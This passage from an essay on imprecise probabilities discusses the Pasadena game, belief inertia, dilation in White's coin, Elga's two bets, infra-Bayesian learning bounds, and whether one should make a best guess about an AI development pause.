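The agent then makes the same choice as someone who gives the game credence 0. Hájek and Smithson can say that the two still differ in their beliefs, but this fits badly with their first argument. By the interpretivist standard they assume there, only the function that gives the game probability 0 makes sense of the preference for $10 in terms of expected utility, so the credal set would seem to exclude the others.

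An agent with sharp credences can also solve this particular problem, since $10 plus the game pays $5 more than $5 plus the game, however the coin lands. In *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008), Mark Colyvan subtracts one option's payoff from the other's in each possible situation before calculating an expectation. The game cancels out, leaving an expected difference of $5. Stochastic dominance gives the same answer. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely to do so for some amounts.

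These methods do not settle every choice. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers a choice between a sure $100 and the game. Neither option dominates, so a theory based on dominance alone permits both. If taking $10 makes the game twice as likely as taking $5 does, the difference between the options has no expectation. Again, neither option dominates, because taking $10 makes both huge gains and huge losses likelier. The function that gives the game probability 0 still favours $10, so a credal set offers some help that Colyvan's method and dominance do not.

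### Weak expectations

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, offers sharp Bayesians another reply. Terrence Fine had shown that a standard set of axioms is consistent with giving the Pasadena game any value. Easwaran suggests that its value should depend on what happens when someone plays repeatedly. With probability 1, the average payoff never converges and eventually takes arbitrarily high and low values. But the probability that the average after *n* plays differs from ln 2 by more than any chosen margin goes to 0 as *n* grows. Easwaran calls ln 2 the game's weak expectation. Someone who keeps paying more than this to play will very probably lose money overall.

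According to Vallentyne and Lauwers, a gamble has a weak expectation if it meets two conditions. First, *x* times the probability of a gain or loss larger than *x* must shrink to 0 as *x* grows. In the Pasadena game, the probability of a gain or loss larger than 2^*n*/*n* is 1/2^*n* from the second toss on, so the product is 1/*n*, which shrinks to 0. Second, if one replaces all gains and losses larger than *x* with 0, the expected value must approach a limit as *x* grows. Taking this limit amounts to adding the terms in order of payoff size, which gives a reason to prefer ln 2 to the other totals.

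A sharp Bayesian can therefore have credence 1/1,000 in playing the game, value that prospect at about 0.07 cents, and compare options in the usual way. If this is legitimate, Hájek and Smithson are wrong to say that no sharp credence could satisfy both demands.

In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen argue that Easwaran's reasoning is not legitimate. They say it relies on neglecting outcomes with a very small probability, but an agent who may neglect such outcomes could ignore only the largest losses, making the game infinitely valuable, or only the largest gains, making it infinitely bad. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* uses a modified version of the game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

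Some gambles have no weak expectation. In the Agnesi game, which Wilkinson also discusses, the payoff can be any number *v*, with probability density 1/(π(1 + *v*²)). A gamble has a weak expectation only if the probability of a gain or loss larger than *x*, multiplied by *x*, shrinks to 0 as *x* grows. In the Agnesi game, that probability is about 2/(π*x*) for large *x*, so the product approaches 2/π. Hájek and Smithson could restate their dilemma with this game, and Easwaran's proposal would not answer it.

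Sprenger and Heesen propose putting a limit on utility. Every gamble then has an expected utility, so the dilemma disappears. They note that without a limit, a rational person would have to trade a long and happy life for a gamble that offers a 1 in 10^100 chance of something even better and otherwise takes away everything they value. A limit is a simple solution for someone thinking about money, but it is less appealing to those who think the value of additional lives never diminishes, however many there already are.

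### Can the agent learn?

Hájek had already used a lower probability of 0 in a 2000 article on Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that believing in God brings infinite happiness if God exists, so belief has infinite expected utility for anyone with a positive credence in God. Hájek replied on behalf of an agnostic whose credence in God ranges from 0 up to some positive number. At 0, the expected utility of belief is finite and may be lower than that of unbelief. A lower probability of 0 provides less guidance here than in the Pasadena case, because the functions with positive values do imply that one should believe. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, finds that E-admissibility and maximality both permit belief. They permit unbelief as well only if a secular life is at least as good as a religious one when there is no God.

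Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, accuses Hájek's agnostic of dogmatism. If *p*(*X*) = 0, then *p*(*X* and *E*) = 0, so conditionalizing on *E* leaves *X* at 0. The agnostic's lower probability for God's existence would therefore stay at 0 even if a voice boomed from above and a sea parted in front of witnesses with cameras. The agnostic would also refuse to pay a penny for a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

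The same objection applies to the Pasadena game. Suppose an agent begins with a credence of [0, 1/1,000] that someone will offer them the game, and then gets evidence that is 1,000 times likelier if the offer is coming than if it isn't. The upper probability rises to about 1/2 but the lower probability stays at 0, so good evidence has only made the agent's credence more indeterminate. This is still better than a sharp credence of 0, which would not change at all, but the agent can never become confident that the offer is coming.

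The guidance in Hájek and Smithson's solution comes from a function that gives the game probability exactly 0, and conditionalization can never raise that value. If they left out this function and kept every positive value up to 1/1,000, the lower probability would still be 0, because the values come arbitrarily close to 0. Evidence of the same strength would not raise it, since values that start close enough to 0 stay close to 0. No function would then give the options an expected utility, so the solution would lose its guidance.

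Susanna Rinard proposes a form of regularity that excludes such functions. As Neiva explains it, every function in the credal set must give a contingent proposition (one that could be true or false) a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Neiva sides with Duncan but thinks that regularity cannot apply at every stage of an inquiry. Learning *E* raises its probability to 1, so the probability of "not *E*" must drop to 0, though "not *E*" is contingent too. That exception doesn't help Hájek and Smithson, whose agent has a lower probability of 0 before any evidence has ruled out the game. Their best reply is that an open mind requires only a positive upper probability. The agent then takes the game seriously, but only in a weak sense if no evidence could ever convince them.

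Lower probabilities that fail to rise are an example of what philosophers call belief inertia, which can also affect beliefs about the coin of unknown bias. Suppose each function in the set treats the agent as if they had already seen two tosses, *a* of them heads, where *a* can be any number from 0 to 2. The probability of heads starts at *a*/2, so the credal set covers the whole range from 0 to 1. After 100 real tosses with 60 heads, the probability is (60 + *a*)/102, and the range narrows sharply, to between about 0.59 and 0.61. But if there is no limit on the number of imaginary tosses, the range stays as wide as before, whatever the real tosses show.

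A defender of credal sets can therefore avoid inertia about the coin by leaving out the most stubborn functions. They can't do this for the Pasadena game, because the agent relies on a completely stubborn function to make decisions. They could instead discard functions that gave the evidence too low a probability, following a rule studied by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The agent could then learn that the game was on offer, but would lose the function they relied on.

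### White's coin

Evidence can also make a sharp credence indeterminate, an effect known as dilation. Roger White gives an example in which an agent has no idea whether a proposition *P* is true, and so has credence [0, 1] in it. A friend who knows the answer covers the two faces of a fair coin, writing "*P*" on one side and "not *P*" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin, and the agent sees "*P*" facing up. The coin has therefore landed heads if *P* is true and tails if it is false. If a function gave *P* probability *x* before the toss, the new probability of heads is

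(1/2 · *x*) / (1/2 · *x* + 1/2 · (1 − *x*)) = *x*.

The agent's credence in heads has widened from 1/2 to [0, 1]. If "not *P*" had come up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − *x*, which covers the same range. So the agent knows before looking that, whatever they see, their credence in heads will become completely indeterminate. White thinks this is absurd, because the agent knows that the coin is fair and seems to learn nothing that bears on how it landed.

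Joyce replies that what the agent sees does bear on how the coin landed. It raises the probability of heads under some functions and lowers it under others, leaving it unchanged only where *x* is 1/2. The agent doesn't know which way the evidence points. Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle*, also thinks the puzzle supports suspending judgement. One can see why by imagining many tosses of the same coin. About half the tosses land heads, but of the tosses that land with "*P*" facing up, all are heads if *P* is true and none are if it is false.

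This seems a good explanation of why the credence should widen, but dilation can still lead to strange choices. Suppose a bet costs $4 and pays $10 if the coin has landed heads. Before looking, the agent values it at $1. After looking, its expected value ranges from −$4 to $6, and an agent using maximin rejects it. An agent who foresees this would rather pay 50 cents than look at the coin, whereas an orthodox Bayesian has no reason to pay to avoid free evidence. E-admissibility permits taking the bet after looking, but doesn't require it. Bradley, who defends credal sets against the charge of dilation in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, thinks people should not expect more, because under severe uncertainty rationality may only rule some options out.

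### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that decision rules for indeterminate credences do not rule out enough. Suppose an agent's credence that it will rain is [0.1, 0.8]. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent cares only about money, and knows that someone will offer A and immediately afterwards B. Their opinion about rain will not change in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is worse whether or not it rains. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would take at least one.

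An agent with a sharp credence in rain will always accept at least one of Levi's pair of bets, A against rain and B on it, because A has a positive expected value if the credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4. But if the agent's credence is [0.1, 0.8], the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If the agent considers each bet as it comes, E-admissibility and maximality permit refusing both.

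A stricter rule could prevent this, such as requiring the agent to bet as if their credence were 0.45, the midpoint of the interval. But then the agent would have an exact price, $45, for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga points out that it is strange for evidence to support an exact price if it is too unspecific to support an exact credence.

Another proposal is that refusing A narrows the agent's credence to [0.6, 0.8], so they then accept B. Elga objects that this changes the agent's beliefs without new evidence. Someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, and confident of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.

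The agent might instead refuse A and plan to accept B, without changing their beliefs. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is considering B, and in another she has only been offered B. Her beliefs about rain and the consequences of accepting B are the same in both. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in one situation and let her refuse it in the other. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, it is unclear why having made one should matter. Elga makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals isn't.

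Levi denies the premise and allows an agent to use different probability functions for the two choices. Elga has no further argument against this, and asks readers to imagine such an agent and agree that the agent is not perfectly rational.

Maximin offers a better reply, at least for an agent who looks ahead. Elga lists it among the rules that can permit refusing both bets, and it does recommend this if the agent considers each bet separately. But an agent who anticipates their later choice will take A and then B. If they take A, they will also take B, because a certain $5 is better than holding A alone, which has a lowest expected value of −$5. If they refuse A, they will refuse B and get nothing. This reply requires no change of belief, and Sally would refuse B in both of her situations. Elga could still object that the rule is too strict, since it sets the most Sally may pay for the $100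 ticket at exactly $10.

Jake Chandler also defends indeterminate credences, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014). He shows that some but not all decision theories for credal sets satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's premise, and argues that Elga gives no good reason to insist on the stronger one. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), compares an agent with indeterminate credences to someone facing a moral dilemma. The agent may act on one probability function now and later change their mind about which one to act on, even if their credal set stays the same. Refusing both bets could then be rational, just as it can be rational to take steps towards one career and then choose another. Anna Mahtani has since argued that people with indeterminate credences will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, and uses this against several replies to Elga.

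Elga's argument also applies to values, not only to credences. Someone who knows all the relevant probabilities but cannot rank two careers may turn down a series of offers that would have left them better off. Philosophers who think such gaps in a person's values can be rational need an answer to this problem anyway, and the same answer might work for indeterminate credences. Hájek and Smithson require only that a rational agent can act decisively at least sometimes. An agent who is permitted to refuse both of Elga's bets can meet that requirement, but may pass up a guaranteed $5.

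## Sets of probabilities in AI reasoning

Some AI researchers use credal sets because ordinary Bayesian learning can fail badly in a world more complex than the learner. The usual proofs that a learner will eventually act well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, an assumption learning theorists call realizability.

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin and begins with equal credence in each. The first is that every toss has a 2/3 chance of heads, and the second is that every toss has a 1/3 chance. The learner then sees the sequence of doubling blocks described earlier: one head, two tails, four heads, and so on. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. The odds are 8 to 1 in its favour after 7 tosses, 32 to 1 against it after 15, 2,048 to 1 in favour after 31, and about two million to 1 against after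 63. Neither hypothesis is true, but the learner becomes more certain with each of these reversals.

Adding hypotheses would help here, but not in general. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, uses less specific hypotheses.

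### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set. That distribution can change from one round to the next and can depend on the agent's past actions.

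Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a city with one road that crosses two others, one leading to the beach and the other to a cinema. The expected total number of leisure trips is constant, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the timing of the traffic lights. A hypothesis can fix the total and leave the split open. An agent that chooses the light settings by maximin then plans for the worst case, in which everyone drives to the destination with the longer wait at its junction, so it can do no better than to set both junctions alike.

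Requiring convex sets makes no difference to maximin, but it can affect E-admissibility. Maximin is unaffected because an option's expected reward under an average of distributions is never lower than its expected reward under the worst of them. For E-admissibility, suppose the credal set contains only two functions, one certain that a hypothesis is true and one certain that it is false. The agent can take a free bet on either side that pays 1 unit if it wins, or take a sure 0.6. Under each function, one of the bets is best, so the sure payment is not E-admissible. Adding the averages of the two functions makes it E-admissible, because it is best when the probability is 1/2.

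Maximin treats the agent as if it were playing against an opponent who picks the worst distribution. Kosoy regards this opponent mainly as a metaphor for whatever is too hard to model. The resulting caution can still cost the agent money. If the probability of drawing a red ball is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent values a bet that pays $100 on red at only $40. It also values the same bet on black at $40, although the two bets together are certain to pay $100.

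### Keeping to a plan

Maximin can recommend one choice in advance and another after the agent learns something. In Ellsberg's urn, a third of the marbles are red and the proportion of blue, *b*, is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Suppose the agent bets on red or blue, and receives 1 unit if the marble drawn is either that colour or yellow.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on red has an expected utility of 1 − *b*, which could be as low as 1/3. A plan to bet on blue has an expected utility of exactly 2/3, so maximin favours blue. The agent then learns that the marble is not yellow. If it conditionalizes every function in the set, the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *b*), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Maximin now favours red. An agent that foresaw this switch would pay up to a third of a unit to avoid learning whether the marble is yellow.

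The infra-Bayesian update avoids the reversal by keeping track of what the agent would have received if the marble had been yellow. For each function, the agent keeps the original probabilities of red and blue, 1/3 and *b*, without dividing them by the probability of the evidence. It also keeps the number 2/3 − *b*, which is the probability of yellow multiplied by the 1 unit that yellow would have paid. The two bets are then worth

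- red: 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*) = 1 − *b*
- blue: *b* + (2/3 − *b*) = 2/3

The plans have the same values as at the start, so the agent still bets on blue. The full rule also rescales the results so that a guaranteed 0 counts as 0 and a guaranteed 1 counts as 1. Rescaling never changes the ranking, and the numbers here are already on the right scale.

| Bet | Lowest value in advance | After conditionalizing each function | After the infra-Bayesian update |
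|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

An agent with a sharp credence does not need the extra term, which would add the same number to both bets and so would not change which is better. In a credal set, the number varies from function to function and can change which function is the worst for a given bet.

The rule solves one of the problems that dilation caused. An agent that used it could look at White's coin and still take the $4 bet it had valued at $1, so it would have no reason to pay to avoid looking. More generally, an agent that starts with the best plan by maximin's standard will not want to abandon that plan after learning something new, though this doesn't show that maximin was the right standard for choosing the plan.

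This way of updating also has a drawback, because the agent's choice can depend on what it would have won from a marble it knows nobody drew. If yellow had paid nothing, the same news would have led the agent to bet on red, since red would be worth 1/3 and blue could be worth 0. Two agents can therefore start with the same credal set, learn the same thing and face the same remaining options, yet choose differently. Elga objected to a similar dependence in the case of Sally, whose choice about a bet was supposed to depend on an offer she had already refused. An infra-Bayesian can reply that the agent is carrying out the plan it judged best, but must then accept that the agent's state after learning depends on its utility function as well as its evidence.

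### What such an agent can learn

Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and observes the outcome. In the simplest version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of outcomes. In Kosoy's version, each arm instead has a fixed but unknown credal set, and the environment may choose any distribution from that set on each round.

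The thesis measures an agent's performance by its regret, which is the total expected reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets, minus the expected total it earns in the worst environment those sets allow. Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that fit the results so far. It chooses the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed expected reward, repeats that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough, and then drops the hypotheses that no longer fit. The agent therefore acts as if the most favorable remaining hypothesis is true, while planning for the worst environment that hypothesis allows.

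Over *N* rounds, the algorithm's regret grows no faster than √*N*, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, so it is about ten times smaller after a hundred times as many rounds. If a large enough gap separates the hypotheses, regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of *N*, again ignoring smaller factors. The number of arms can be infinite.

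These results depend on strong assumptions. A finite list of numbers must describe each hypothesis, and the credal sets must come from equations about expected outcomes, not inequalities. Ellsberg's urn qualifies, because the only constraint is that red has probability exactly 1/3. A coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8 does not, at least if the agent observes only heads or tails. Kosoy shows that the restriction to equations is hard to remove. In one family of problems that approaches the case of inequalities, the regret of any algorithm over *N* rounds grows at least as fast as *N* to the power (*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1), where *D* is the dimension of the space of arms. When *D* is 21, the power is 0.9, so the agent's average regret per round falls very slowly at best.

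Appel and Kosoy allow a much wider range of hypotheses. They define a quantity that measures how much reward an agent could be losing while its observations are still too similar for it to tell the relevant hypotheses apart. If this quantity shrinks quickly enough as the observations become more precise, and the agent can make good enough predictions, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows as the number of rounds raised to a power below 1.

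Appel and Kosoy also improve on earlier results for robust Markov decision processes. In these problems an agent moves through a series of states, and the environment chooses each transition's probabilities from a set. Engineers often use them to prepare a system trained in simulation for some differences between the simulation and the real world. Appel and Kosoy's agent instead learns directly from the environment it acts in. With *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and *T* episodes, their bound on regret is about *H*√(*S*³*AT*). An earlier bound by Yi Tian and colleagues was about *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3), although one factor of *H* comes from weaker assumptions about rewards.

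The new bound grows more slowly with *T* but faster with *S*. Ignoring that factor of *H*, constants and logarithms, it is better only after about *S*⁷*A* episodes, or 20 million for a problem with ten states and two actions. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one could match its dependence on *T*. This is a significant gap because the theory is motivated by the limits of real agents.

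Even so, the results partly answer the worry that nobody could learn in a world with indeterminate chances. Dorr's physicist could never become confident of an exact decay rate, because no experiment could rule out the hypothesis that the chance was [0, 1]. Experiments cannot rule it out in Appel and Kosoy's framework either, but it does not stop an agent from acting well. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a successful agent eventually gets, on average, about as much reward as the most favourable true one guarantees. A hypothesis on which anything might happen guarantees very little, so the agent loses nothing by acting on a more informative one. The results therefore help someone who wants to act well more than a physicist who wants to know the decay rate.

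The theory still requires the agent to have a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis no longer has to describe the environment completely and exactly. If an arm always pays 0.8 but the agent's most informative true hypothesis is that it pays at least 0.7, the theory guarantees only about 0.7.

### Performance and rationality

Hájek and Smithson ask what rationality permits or demands, while Kosoy and Appel ask which methods have provable guarantees. These questions can have different answers. Levi thought that even superhumans should sometimes have indeterminate credences. But the argument from complexity for infra-Bayesian hypotheses applies only to agents too limited to represent their environment, so an agent with unlimited computing power might not need them.

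In Hájek and Smithson's paper, indeterminacy belongs to the agent's credences, whereas in infra-Bayesianism a set describes how the environment may behave, which makes it more like an indeterminate chance. One of Appel and Kosoy's algorithms illustrates the difference, because its hypotheses are sets but its odds on each round form a single probability distribution. The algorithm works like a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts are too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm chooses the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which prevents any of them from profiting indefinitely.

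An orthodox Bayesian could therefore accept the theorems and deny that they give anyone a reason to have indeterminate credences. Such a Bayesian would find it harder to accept how the agent chooses. It picks at random, with probabilities designed to keep its losses low under all the hypotheses it has not ruled out, rather than simply maximising expected reward according to its forecasts.

The theory does not apply to the Pasadena game, because Appel and Kosoy assume that the reward on each round lies between 0 and 1. They do not cite Hájek and Smithson, and the work they cite on imprecise probability is a general introduction. Their project seems to share ideas with Hájek and Smithson's without being derived from it.

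### Declining to make a best guess

Hájek and Smithson have more directly influenced a debate about how to do good in the distant future. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, takes the term "indeterminate" partly from their paper. But DiGiovanni gives an argument closer to the one from thin evidence, and treats degrees of belief as basic judgements of plausibility, not as whatever best explains a person's behaviour.

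The main example is whether a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might give an advantage to less cautious developers who ignored it. Someone who has weighed many such considerations may think that the evidence favours neither answer, without thinking that the two are equally likely. DiGiovanni represents this with an interval of credences, such as [0.45, 0.65], that a pause would reduce the risk.

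A sharp credence and an interval respond differently to a little more evidence. Suppose more people sign a letter in favour of a pause, which is 1.1 times as likely if a pause would help as if it wouldn't. A sharp credence of 0.5 rises to about 0.52, which is enough for the person to favour a pause. The interval moves to about [0.47, 0.67] and still includes 0.5, so a person with that interval remains undecided.

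DiGiovanni uses maximality to rule out options and suggests choosing among the rest on other grounds, such as a duty to address present injustices. One could instead average the functions in the credal set, but there is often no privileged way to weight them. As in the earlier example of ice in clouds, weights that are even under one description of a problem can be uneven under another.

A commenter on the post objects, as Carr does to intervals, that it is also arbitrary which functions belong in the credal set. DiGiovanni replies that any formal model of vague beliefs will have somewhat arbitrary boundaries, but that a sharp credence adds a further arbitrary choice about how to weigh the evidence. That is a reason to think intervals are less arbitrary, but it doesn't settle how wide they should be. DiGiovanni says they should be narrower when there is more evidence, which leaves a lot to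 individual judgement. Another commenter notes that no single prior can suit every possible environment, and expects the same to be true of sets of priors.

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton thinks the only question left is how wide the range of probabilities should be. Most people would find it silly if a friend put the chance of rain at 0.50496847, and Clifton takes this to show that they already accept some imprecision. But an orthodox Bayesian can find it silly too, since the example doesn't show whether the friend has no exact probability or has one but doesn't know it.

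A more practical objection is that refusing to give a number might waste information, since the best forecasters of geopolitical events give exact probabilities and do much better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that their success may favour fairly precise credences about such events, but doubts that it is much evidence for precision about the distant future, where nobody has a track record.

Another commenter thinks DiGiovanni's point is already part of infra-Bayesianism, since almost every environment is more complex than the people in it. DiGiovanni answers that complexity alone doesn't determine how to weigh conflicting evidence, and doubts that most infra-Bayesians would suspend judgement about the pause. DiGiovanni's decision rule, maximality, may also permit both supporting and opposing a pause, while the infra-Bayesian rule, maximin, would usually select one.

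The same commenter argues that a person's best guess matters when they have to choose between two options. DiGiovanni replies that a person can choose for reasons unrelated to the guess. This works if they have such reasons, but someone who cares only about total consequences has none. They could still suspend judgement about the pause, but maximality wouldn't help them decide whether to support it.
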